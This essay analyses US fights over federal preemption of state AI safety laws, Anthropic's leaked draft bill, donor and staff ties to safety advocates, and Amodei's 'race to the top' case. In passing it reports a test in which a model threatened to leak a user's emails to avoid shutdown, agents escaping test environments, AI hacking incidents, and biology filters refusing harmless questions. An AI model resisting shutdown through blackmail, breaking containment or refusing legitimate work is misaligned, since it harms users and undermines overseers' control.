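In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill. Amodei opposed the moratorium in a guest essay for The New York Times on 5 June. He called it "too blunt", according to TechRepublic. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported that he described an internal test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to expose a user's private emails unless the operator cancelled a plan to shut it down. He compared such tests to wind tunnel trials, which reveal an aircraft's defects before anyone flies in it.

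The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Given that margin, the moratorium would almost certainly have failed without Amodei's opposition, so his essay is better evidence of Anthropic's position than of its influence. Had the moratorium become law, it would probably have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, which the state passed that September.

House Republican leaders tried again in November, seeking support to add a moratorium to the annual defence bill, according to StateScoop. Trump declared that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard", but this attempt failed too.

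### Executive Order 14365

Trump then acted without Congress. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* describes a leaked draft of his order, in which the administration dismissed SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk and blamed such laws on people pursuing "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

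An executive order cannot void a state law by itself. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), pointed out that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. To block one, the administration has to persuade a court that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to eliminate state laws either.

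The administration has had more success against state AI laws through pressure than through court rulings. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53 that would have required published safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the state senate. Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. Other states were less discouraged, and Illinois enacted its audit law in 2026 despite the order.

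### Anthropic's condition of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft from which FRONTIER later developed. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a word that critics thought was hard to distinguish from "eliminated", according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

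In a letter about the draft, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use its freeze to get state measures struck down in court. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Two large technology trade groups supported the draft.

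About a week later, Anthropic published its own framework, which took a position on preemption much closer to the critics'. Anthropic wrote that Congress should leave state law alone until it passes a federal law at least as strong as the toughest measures in the framework. Even then, Congress should displace state law only on specific subjects, such as testing for catastrophic risk, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. Under the proposal, courts would resolve doubts in favour of the states, people could still bring claims under state law, and complying with the federal rules would not by itself be a defence for a developer.

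Anthropic did not say whether the measures "proposed" in the framework include those it offered as options for legislators, and how demanding the condition is depends on the answer. The options include several of the strongest measures, such as licences for evaluators and an agency that could act on a finding of significant risk. If options count, even FRONTIER would not justify preemption, because its computing threshold is ten times higher than Anthropic's and it does not cover the risks of automated AI research. If only firm recommendations count, Congress could preempt state laws without giving anyone the power to stop a model.

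### What the leaked draft would override

FRONTIER, introduced in July, was narrower than the June discussion draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not spare laws already on the books.

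Anthropic's October draft would preempt state law in much the same three areas, but it goes further on whether a state can stop a model.

| State power | Anthropic's June condition | FRONTIER as introduced | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Stand until Congress passes a law as strong as the framework | Fall | Fall |
| Laws protecting children | Stand | Stand | Stand |
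| Lawsuits for damages under general state law | Stand | Stand | Stand |
| Suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Apparently stands | Apparently stands under general state law | Barred, for legislatures and courts |

Stanciuc said that the draft also leaves civil rights laws alone. Cimino said that it lets states deal with whistleblowers and favours state powers where the text is ambiguous. Under the draft, the family of a child harmed by a chatbot could still sue, as could the victims of a catastrophe.

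But damages come after the harm, and the draft would take away a power states could use beforehand. Suppose a developer's AI agents twice break out of a test environment, and a state attorney general asks a state court to halt the tests until the developer can contain them. Today a judge could grant that request under ordinary state law if the danger were serious enough. Under the draft, the state court could not halt the tests if the attorney general's case rested on the risk of a catastrophe. Only the Commerce Department could seek a halt on those grounds, in the federal court in Washington.

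Calvin called this the most outrageous part of the preemption clause. In comments that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he objected that it would take away general powers that state courts have long used to protect the public. If Commerce could win such cases easily, moving them to Washington might at least make decisions quicker and more consistent.

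Bores argued that under Anthropic's own June condition the draft should not preempt any state law, because it was weaker than the framework and weaker than some existing state laws on internal use, reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He is clearly right if the condition is read strictly. A looser reading gives Anthropic more of a defence, because the draft does require outside evaluation, published reports and security measures. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* went a little further than Bores, reporting that preemption contradicted the company's June statement. However, Anthropic had never ruled out preemption, so there is a contradiction only if the draft is too weak to count as a strong federal law.

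The Massachusetts proposal makes Anthropic's position look odder. In early September Anthropic supported the proposed evaluations every four months, while OpenAI and Google opposed them. That same month it was showing congressional offices a draft that would have overridden state rules on third-party evaluation. A company can consistently support strong state rules until a national rule replaces them, but the national rule should then be at least as strong.

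Cimino conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough". In his statement, which Mowshowitz reprinted, he promised that Anthropic would make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's capacity to shut down a model. This seems to change the substance as well as the wording, since the leaked text took third-party evaluation away from the states. But Cimino did not promise that state courts could still suspend a model, which is a different power from requiring a laboratory to be able to shut one down.

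### The case for a trade

Anthropic argues that Congress can offer something better in return for preempting state laws. SB 53 and RAISE came from two states, and a federal law would clearly cover developers wherever they worked. It could also draw on national security agencies, which no state controls. Cimino said that any trade should produce a national policy stronger and broader than the states could achieve separately. He cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as fields where federal rules already displace state ones.

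The trade is also about votes, because each side needs votes from the other. Cimino said that some members of Congress have deep reservations about any AI law that does not also limit regulation. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that supporters of preemption could not get it without bipartisan compromise. The policy writer Dean Ball had already drafted a statute with such a bargain, combining transparency duties for the largest developers with preemption of state rules on how companies design, train and release models.

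Businesses add that fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that federal preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, about $561 billion of it from extra tax revenue as companies adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

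This argument supports preempting state AI laws in general much better than it supports preempting the frontier safety laws. SB 53 and RAISE are very similar, and their main duties fall only on very large developers, which can afford a compliance department. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. Those requirements do conflict, but they are unrelated to catastrophic risk. He also worried about small businesses, which SB 53 and RAISE largely exempt.

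### The advocates' reply

The advocates answer that the state laws are the only binding rules in the United States made specifically for catastrophic AI risk, and that Congress might remove them before replacing them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants compulsory audits, praised FRONTIER as the strongest federal proposal so far. But AVERI asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. FRONTIER's licensed evaluators might take eighteen months to start work. If preemption took effect when the President signed the bill, Illinois's audits could end long before they did.

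They also argue that a fixed federal law would become outdated. In Hashim's article, Nat Purser of AVERI said that if Congress is going to preempt many state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Anthropic's draft would not create such a system. This objection applies less to FRONTIER, but a hostile or indifferent administration could leave its minimum requirements weak, and the states could not make up for it.

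Recent history supports the advocates on this point. California dropped audits from SB 53 in September 2025. In 2026, Illinois required annual audits, and by September Massachusetts was considering evaluations every four months. Congress enacted no comparable law in that time. If it had passed a transparency law with subject-limited preemption in 2025, neither Illinois nor Massachusetts could have gone further. Fiefia said of a proposed three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

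Existing state laws require fairly little of developers, and a good federal law would easily be worth more, so the states would mostly lose the chance to write stronger laws later. That trade will seem fair to someone who expects Congress to keep improving its law, but anyone who expects Congress to act once and then leave the subject alone for a decade should want a great deal in return for the states' freedom to respond.

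Few of these critics object to a national standard in itself. Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve direct conflicts. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress sets a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that treats the federal standard as a ceiling.

### Trahan's floor and the new Congress

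Under Trahan's 19 November outline, a new FRONTIER Act would preempt only weaker state laws, "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Massachusetts evaluations would therefore survive if they gave more protection than the federal rule.

That comparison would sometimes be difficult. For example, federal law might require one evaluation a year by a licensed evaluator with full access to the model, while a state requires three by anyone the developer chooses. The state's evaluations would be more frequent but probably less reliable. A judge's answer might depend on whether he or she compared the two laws provision by provision or as a whole. Without the full text of Trahan's bill, it was not clear who would decide or how. A good bill would name someone to make the comparison, since developers and states would otherwise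 spend years in court over it.

The industry objects that a federal floor would leave much the same patchwork as before. Schruers said the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and that preemption for its own sake was not the aim. A floor would harmonise only the minimum. Because developers usually sell the same model everywhere, the state with the strictest rules could end up setting the practice for the whole country. That doesn't trouble advocates who want stricter rules, but a company may reasonably ask why voters in one state should decide for the other forty-nine. The burden would be heaviest if states required incompatible evaluation methods rather than just more evaluation.

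A floor also removes most of what the industry stood to gain from the trade. Before the midterms, Democrats who wanted a federal safety law needed Republican votes in both chambers, and preemption was the obvious thing to offer in return. Democrats will control both chambers from January. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments, Lau and colleagues reported. If Congress does nothing, more states will probably pass their own laws. That outcome is more acceptable to advocates than to technology companies, so the companies now have more reason to offer concessions.

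Mowshowitz had foreseen this when he asked in October why anyone should accept the central compromise just before Congress was likely to change hands. He had warned that safety advocates would need to fight this kind of bill in the weeks between the election and the new Congress, when Republicans would have their last chance to pass preemption. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and perhaps a vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that after the election he still hoped the House would approve the summer's legislation before the new members took their seats on 3 January.

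The Democrats' new majorities can block preemption but can't enact a floor alone. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) noted that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, and he could veto Trahan's bill. If every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, 31 and 11 more than the Democrats have. They may still have to offer Republicans something on preemption to get a law that Trump will sign. None of the three speakers on the December panel was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Fiefia expected more from the bipartisan work in the states.

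## Money and staff ties between funders, advocacy groups and Anthropic

Some funders of the safety advocates also invested in Anthropic, and a co-founder of the field's best-known grantmaker is married to Anthropic's president. Anthropic's staff have since promised billions of dollars to charity, and groups that lobby on AI bills could receive some of it. All of these people have a financial interest in how the law treats Anthropic. Weak rules don't always serve that interest, and some of these people have funded groups that wanted much stricter ones.

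### The early investors

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested in it. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, a news report from before the company went public, listed Tallinn among the investors who stood to gain. A law that made releasing models slower or more expensive could lower the value of his shares, unless it hurt Anthropic's competitors more.

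Tallinn's known donations to the advocates conflict with his financial interest in Anthropic. He has funded Encode, which sponsored SB 1047 in the form Anthropic wanted to change, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause. He also appears to have given $1 million in 2024 to the Center for AI Safety or its lobbying arm. Someone who wanted only to protect an investment in Anthropic would have chosen other groups. Still, anyone who reports that Tallinn funds a group that lobbies on AI should also mention that he invested in one of the companies affected.

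Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from them, according to an Associated Press article that KSL carried. Part of the conflict of interest remains, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic's share price rises, and less if a strict licensing law makes it fall. The couple have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check whether it funds any groups that lobby on AI.

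Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, once held about 8% of Anthropic. After his fraud brought FTX down, its bankruptcy estate sold Anthropic shares to institutional investors in 2024 for $884 million, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from Augment, a marketplace for private companies' shares. The money was for FTX's creditors, so FTX had nothing to gain from the state laws of 2025 or the federal bills of 2026. Its collapse still affects how charities think about relying on one rich donor.

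### Open Philanthropy's links with Anthropic

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made its last grant to the Center for AI Safety in 2023, before Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047. Its grants helped build the organisation whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill, but they don't show that the foundation asked for the bill or approved of it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance, was also an Anthropic director until May 2024. He helped decide which policy groups got money while he had a legal duty to a company that some of them wanted regulated. He left the board two months before Anthropic sent its first letter about SB 1047, so the tie is weak evidence about that letter. It is more relevant to the grants the foundation made, or declined to make, in the years before.

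Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had a longer-lasting conflict of interest. Before he worked for Anthropic, he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei, but declined to say how large it was. He was then exploring work on safety standards for AI companies, and said he might only advise, without formal powers, or give up the work because of the conflict. He also believed that the policies he favoured would, if anything, lower the value of the shares. One critic replied that the conflict was more alarming if he was influencing national policy.

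The size of the financial interest became clearer after Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares to the public. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Daniela Amodei held about 241 million shares before the offering, including her husband's options and stock units. At the offering price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. If a new law reduced the share price by a tenth, the holding would lose about $2 billion. If the couple applied the founders' 80% pledge to the whole holding, charities would bear $1.6 billion of that loss and the couple $400 million.

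Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025 without announcing it, and Fortune reported the move after he updated his LinkedIn profile. He worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy and later led development of the version Anthropic announced in February 2026. Many of the bills build on such policies, but his work on Anthropic's doesn't show that he shaped the company's position on any particular bill.

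Karnofsky no longer runs the foundation, and Alexander Berger is now its chief executive. No recusal policy for grants that affect Anthropic is publicly known. A useful policy would specify who decides on grants to groups that lobby on AI, whether those people or their families own shares in AI companies, and who takes over the decision if they do. Personal disclosures like Karnofsky's are better than nothing, but they leave each person to decide how much to reveal and how to handle the conflict of interest. Another researcher who moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic considered refusing his equity, partly because of the example it would set, but decided to accept the shares and the conflict for now.

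Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, the publication whose editor, Shakeel Hashim, wrote one of the harshest criticisms of Anthropic's draft federal bill. Transformer discloses the funding in its articles. The grants evidently did not stop it from attacking Anthropic, though readers can reasonably keep them in mind when it writes about Coefficient itself.

Several groups that want strong AI laws have no known ties of this sort, including Economic Security California Action, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. They reached some of the same positions without Tallinn's or Moskovitz's money.

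### The money that Anthropic's people have promised

Anthropic's stock market debut created a much larger pool of money than the one that built the advocacy groups. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described where the new money would come from and when. In the table, the estimates of staff pledges and matching shares are from TechCrunch and assume about $95 a share. The founders' figure is from AP and uses the offering price. The value of the company's own fund is for 23 November, when the shares closed at $87.64.

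| Source | Approximate value | When it could reach charities | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No announced timetable | Anthropic |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | The employee |
| Shares that Anthropic adds to staff pledges | $53 billion | After staff donate | The employee's gift triggers the match |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Some from about spring 2027, the rest within a year of the offering | Each founder |

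About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for every share pledged by newer ones. If an early researcher pledges $10 million, the total donation is $40 million. Other shareholders bear much of the cost because the shares Anthropic gives away dilute theirs. Weinberg noted in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the programme already appears in the company's accounts as a non-cash expense.

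The founders' pledges are the largest and the least certain. The S-1 calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no binding amounts, dates or recipients. The money pledged by staff may also take years to reach working charities, because many donors will use donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing on the money.

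Pledging shares also affects who controls Anthropic. Mowshowitz reviewed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that employees get special voting shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged to charity. Together with the founders, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the outside body that elects most of the board. Chief executive Dario Amodei can also vote about 4.6 million shares held by donor-advised funds, according to Financial Express. Shares in the company's own fund carry no votes.

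Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested staff would probably favour effective altruist and AI safety organisations. The staff pledges and the company's matching shares come to about $76 billion. If 1% of that went to safety groups, they would get $760 million, almost 150 times Open Philanthropy's first grant to the Center for AI Safety, which was $5.16 million. Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

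Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* looked at who might guide these gifts. Coefficient now advises outside donors and manages funds they can join, and Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation offer similar services. Much of the new money could therefore pass through people who already choose grants in the effective altruism movement. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for a recent effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. They made up less than 1% of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, many of whom may prefer to give to malaria nets, animal welfare or the schools they attended.

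Tax law also makes some safety groups easier to fund than others. A donor-advised fund can easily support a research charity, but it generally can't pay for a lobbying organisation's campaigns, so the Center for AI Safety would be a more natural recipient than its Action Fund. Anthropic has also promised, in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), that none of the equity in its own fund will pay for lobbying or political giving. But a grant for research can free a group's other money for lobbying, so neither limit completely separates the donations from policy.

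Independent evaluators are in an especially awkward position. The federal bills would create paid work for them, which gives them a reason to support compulsory evaluation. Karnofsky pointed out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the safety community and could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to review companies' work. Transformer gave METR, which tests AI models, and AVERI as examples of nonprofits that might do such reviews. Anthropic's June framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer.

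Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $20 million, of which $8 million comes from Anthropic employees. It owns no Anthropic shares, and the company pays it nothing, but it may still worry that calling a Claude model dangerous would offend the people who provide 40% of its budget. A rule that covered only payments from the company would miss this problem. A law could require evaluators to disclose donations from a developer's staff and disqualify those that get more than a set share of their income from such donations.

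Transformer thought that PauseAI, MIRI and the campaign group Evitable, which want to stop frontier development, were unlikely to get much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone doesn't prove this, because grantmakers turn down most applicants and may doubt that protests work. But whatever donors intend, legislators will hear more often from groups that accept continued development if those groups can hire more staff than groups that don't.

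### What the advocacy groups would accept

Encode has one of the clearest published rules on such money. Encode would have to turn down money from Dario Amodei but could accept it from a junior researcher at Anthropic. If the researcher gave $1 million and Anthropic added $3 million, the $3 million would seem to be corporate money, which Encode refuses. The rule is less clear about gifts made through a donor-advised fund or a grantmaker that pools money from many donors.

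Other safety groups have said little publicly about whether they would accept gifts of Anthropic shares. That doesn't show they would, but it leaves them free to decide after they know the size of the offer, which is a bad time to write a policy. They could say now whether they would disclose such gifts and how much of their budget could come from one company's staff.

Charities in the wider movement have been preparing. Sam Anschell of Coefficient advised organisations to expect more press attention and to invest early in "high-integrity conduct". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told AP that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. They learned this in 2022, when grantees of FTX's charitable arm lost promised money and faced demands to return what they had received. Similar demands are unlikely with Anthropic's shares, which come from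 a real business. Relying on Anthropic donors would still be risky, because hundreds of them hold their wealth in the same shares and would all lose money at once if the price fell.

### Election spending

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. It gave the first $20 million in February 2026 and announced the rest on 21 July. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads the group. He has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has criticised SB 53, a bill Anthropic supported in 2025, as too weak to be a federal standard.

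Many journalists first described Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action as support for candidates. Birnbaum reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* that it would strengthen the advocates in congressional races. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* later established that Anthropic had barred the use of the money in federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor the group had mentioned this until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Transformer argued that the ambiguity had helped Public First Action look like a stronger rival to its opponents. In July Anthropic described a broader restriction, under which neither of its donations could influence "the election of any candidate for federal, state, or local office" (quoted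 in PYMNTS, *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*, 2026).

Even with the restriction on how it is used, Anthropic's gift can allow Public First Action to spend more on elections. The group is a type of nonprofit that may do election work as long as this isn't its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean less than half of its spending. If it had $20 million from Anthropic and $20 million from other donors, it could spend Anthropic's share on public education and nearly all the rest on elections. Without Anthropic's gift, it would have to keep its election spending below $10 million. This example illustrates the rules and doesn't describe the group's actual spending. When Transformer looked at the federal filings, it found only $50,000 passing from Public First Action to an allied super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give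 to candidates.

Education and campaigning are also hard to tell apart. One Public First Action advertisement said that New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Tax law doesn't necessarily treat this as election work, because the advertisement never tells anyone how to vote. The group also advertised in support of Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator running for governor of Tennessee, while an allied super PAC supported Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The campaign for Blackburn was to highlight her work on children's online safety, and the one for Ricketts his support for keeping advanced chips from China. Neither subject has much to do with who may stop a dangerous model, but Anthropic would gain from export controls on chips because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

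Individuals at Anthropic have given to elections more directly than the company has. Amodei donated $1 million to a super PAC in the Public First network, and several employees gave another $2.15 million in one quarter, according to The Hill, as cited in the Hindustan Times article *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. The restriction on the company's gifts does not cover these donations, which are far smaller than the gifts to Public First Action.

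The opposing side has much more money for elections. Leading the Future and its affiliated super PACs had disclosed $50 million in donations by the time of Transformer's report and claimed to have raised $125 million. Their donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, as well as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies. These donors would benefit from light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. The three super PACs allied with Public First Action had disclosed $3.48 million in spending at that point. Meta has its own committees, which focus on state elections.

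Leading the Future spent early to defeat Alex Bores, a safety advocate and sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in New York. Bores later criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill, so candidates the industry opposed were not always Anthropic's allies.

It is harder to say whether safety groups and Anthropic backed the same candidates. Advocacy groups that are charities are not allowed to endorse candidates, and Anthropic barred its own donations from being spent on elections. The clearest overlap is in the Public First network, where Carson's allies and Anthropic's employees supported the same committees. Those committees ask candidates to favour AI safeguards in general. Candidates who do could support either FRONTIER or Anthropic's weaker draft, so the shared spending is weak evidence of which bill the donors wanted.

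## Anthropic's defence of compromise, and the replies to it

Anthropic's leaders have a theory that would justify both the company's commercial ambitions and its compromises over legislation. According to this theory, a careful company that builds some of the most capable models can raise its competitors' standards, and lawmakers will take its advice seriously. It must succeed commercially to stay in that position, so it can't sacrifice too much business. It should also prefer a modest law that can pass to a strict one that will fail. Dario Amodei has stated the first parts of this theory many times. He came closest to stating the last part, about legislation, in June 2026, when he defended his earlier support for transparency laws by saying that nothing stronger had seemed possible.

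### The race to the top

Amodei calls the effect on competitors a "race to the top". His fullest account of it is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), an essay published on 30 November. He starts from the claim that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models and on how governments regulate them. He argues that one careful company can therefore reduce the risk from everyone's models. Other companies can copy the safety techniques it publishes and compete with it for researchers who care about safety, and they face a public better informed by its reports. Amodei denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

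Amodei's main evidence is about hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits came because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check this. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea, but wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give the other company a false impression of how much it matters to recruits.

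Amodei says that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead in return for slower development or a stricter law and still influence other companies. How much it could give up depends on how quickly a company loses influence as it falls behind, which nobody has measured.

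### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, after Anthropic's draft federal bill leaked, Nathan Calvin published a list of nine actions by the company that he found worrying. The table gives Amodei's answer to each, based on Mowshowitz's summary.

| What Calvin listed | How Amodei answered |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business that began before he called for a slowdown |
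| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks | The same |
| Heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| A new Responsible Scaling Policy without the old promise to pause | The company needed flexibility |
| A separate, weaker framework for legal compliance, with nothing binding on internal use | The company needed flexibility |
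| A letter to Congress, later withdrawn in part, that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfigured test | Could have been handled better |
| The remark "you can't do safety from second place", after the White House accord on AI | Could have been handled better |
| The draft federal bill | Could have been handled better |

Amodei told Calvin that many of these items followed from the race to the top. He then listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a cost to its business, and said they far outweighed the items on Calvin's list.

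Amodei's best examples concern products. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February but delayed their general release until June, after it had built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then it offered them only to selected partners, for defence. Amodei thinks the company lost a significant part of its lead of several months as a result. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their models as more permissive. He added that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies controlled from China, even when they operate through other countries, and that it has supported export controls on chips despite objections from partners it depends on.

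A company that cared only about revenue would probably not have done all this. Mowshowitz accepts that the actions were costly, although he thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. But Calvin also complained about legislation, and product decisions don't answer that complaint, because a company can hold back its own dangerous model and still draft a bill that makes it hard for the government to stop a competitor from releasing one.

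Amodei's answer about ordinary business is weaker. He is right that Anthropic made those decisions before he asked the industry to slow down, but computing power ordered before September can train models for years. If he now thinks AI is improving too fast, it is fair to ask what Anthropic will do with that computing power.

He took responsibility for the last three items, though Mowshowitz understood him to think that the right number of mistakes for a company is more than zero. This is a reasonable view of a badly worded letter or an unwise remark, but it is less convincing about a bill, which takes time to write and which the company showed to several congressional offices before anyone leaked it.

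### Influence on competitors and on lawmakers

Amodei's theory has had at least one quick success with competitors. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to what an employee has. OpenAI made the same commitment. The White House accord, which six technology companies signed that month, recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

However, OpenAI had its own reasons, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Similarly, other laboratories adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulatory pressure on all the companies could also explain why their frameworks look alike. Mowshowitz adds that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators quite the access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

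State legislators have valued Anthropic's support, as the amendments to SB 1047 showed, partly because the company builds the models they wanted to regulate. The same arguments from a nonprofit would not have shown that a developer could operate under the law.

The Trump administration has been much less receptive. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In his 2025 reply, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, Amodei stressed that the company had a $200 million defence contract, that the government used Claude for classified work and that he supported the President's AI Action Plan. In February 2026 the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon. Having a model the government wanted to use had not given the company much protection, let alone influence over policy.

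Members of Congress listen to Amodei, but some want more than he does. When he called for a slowdown in September, Representative Ted Lieu thanked him for his leadership and asked him to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models. Representative Ro Khanna said the plan didn't go "nearly far enough", according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Khanna wanted to stop AI systems from improving themselves and to impose criminal penalties on companies whose models do illegal things.

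Influence helps Anthropic's case only if the company uses it to get a stronger law than Congress would otherwise have passed. Shakeel Hashim bases his criticism on this point. He describes influence in Washington as a big part of Anthropic's reason for leading on AI. Anthropic then used that influence to offer lawmakers a bill that he considers much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, doubts that Amodei should have the seat. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race. He asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. Amodei himself said in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

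### Whether modest laws lead to stronger ones

The argument for a modest law rests on the expected reduction in risk. Suppose a strict law would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 40% but has only a 10% chance of passing, while a modest law would cut it by 10% and has a 60% chance. The expected reduction is 4% for the strict law and 6% for the modest one, so a careful company should support the modest one. But if public alarm raises the strict law's chance to 30%, its expected reduction is 12%, which is more than the modest law would achieve even if it were certain to pass.

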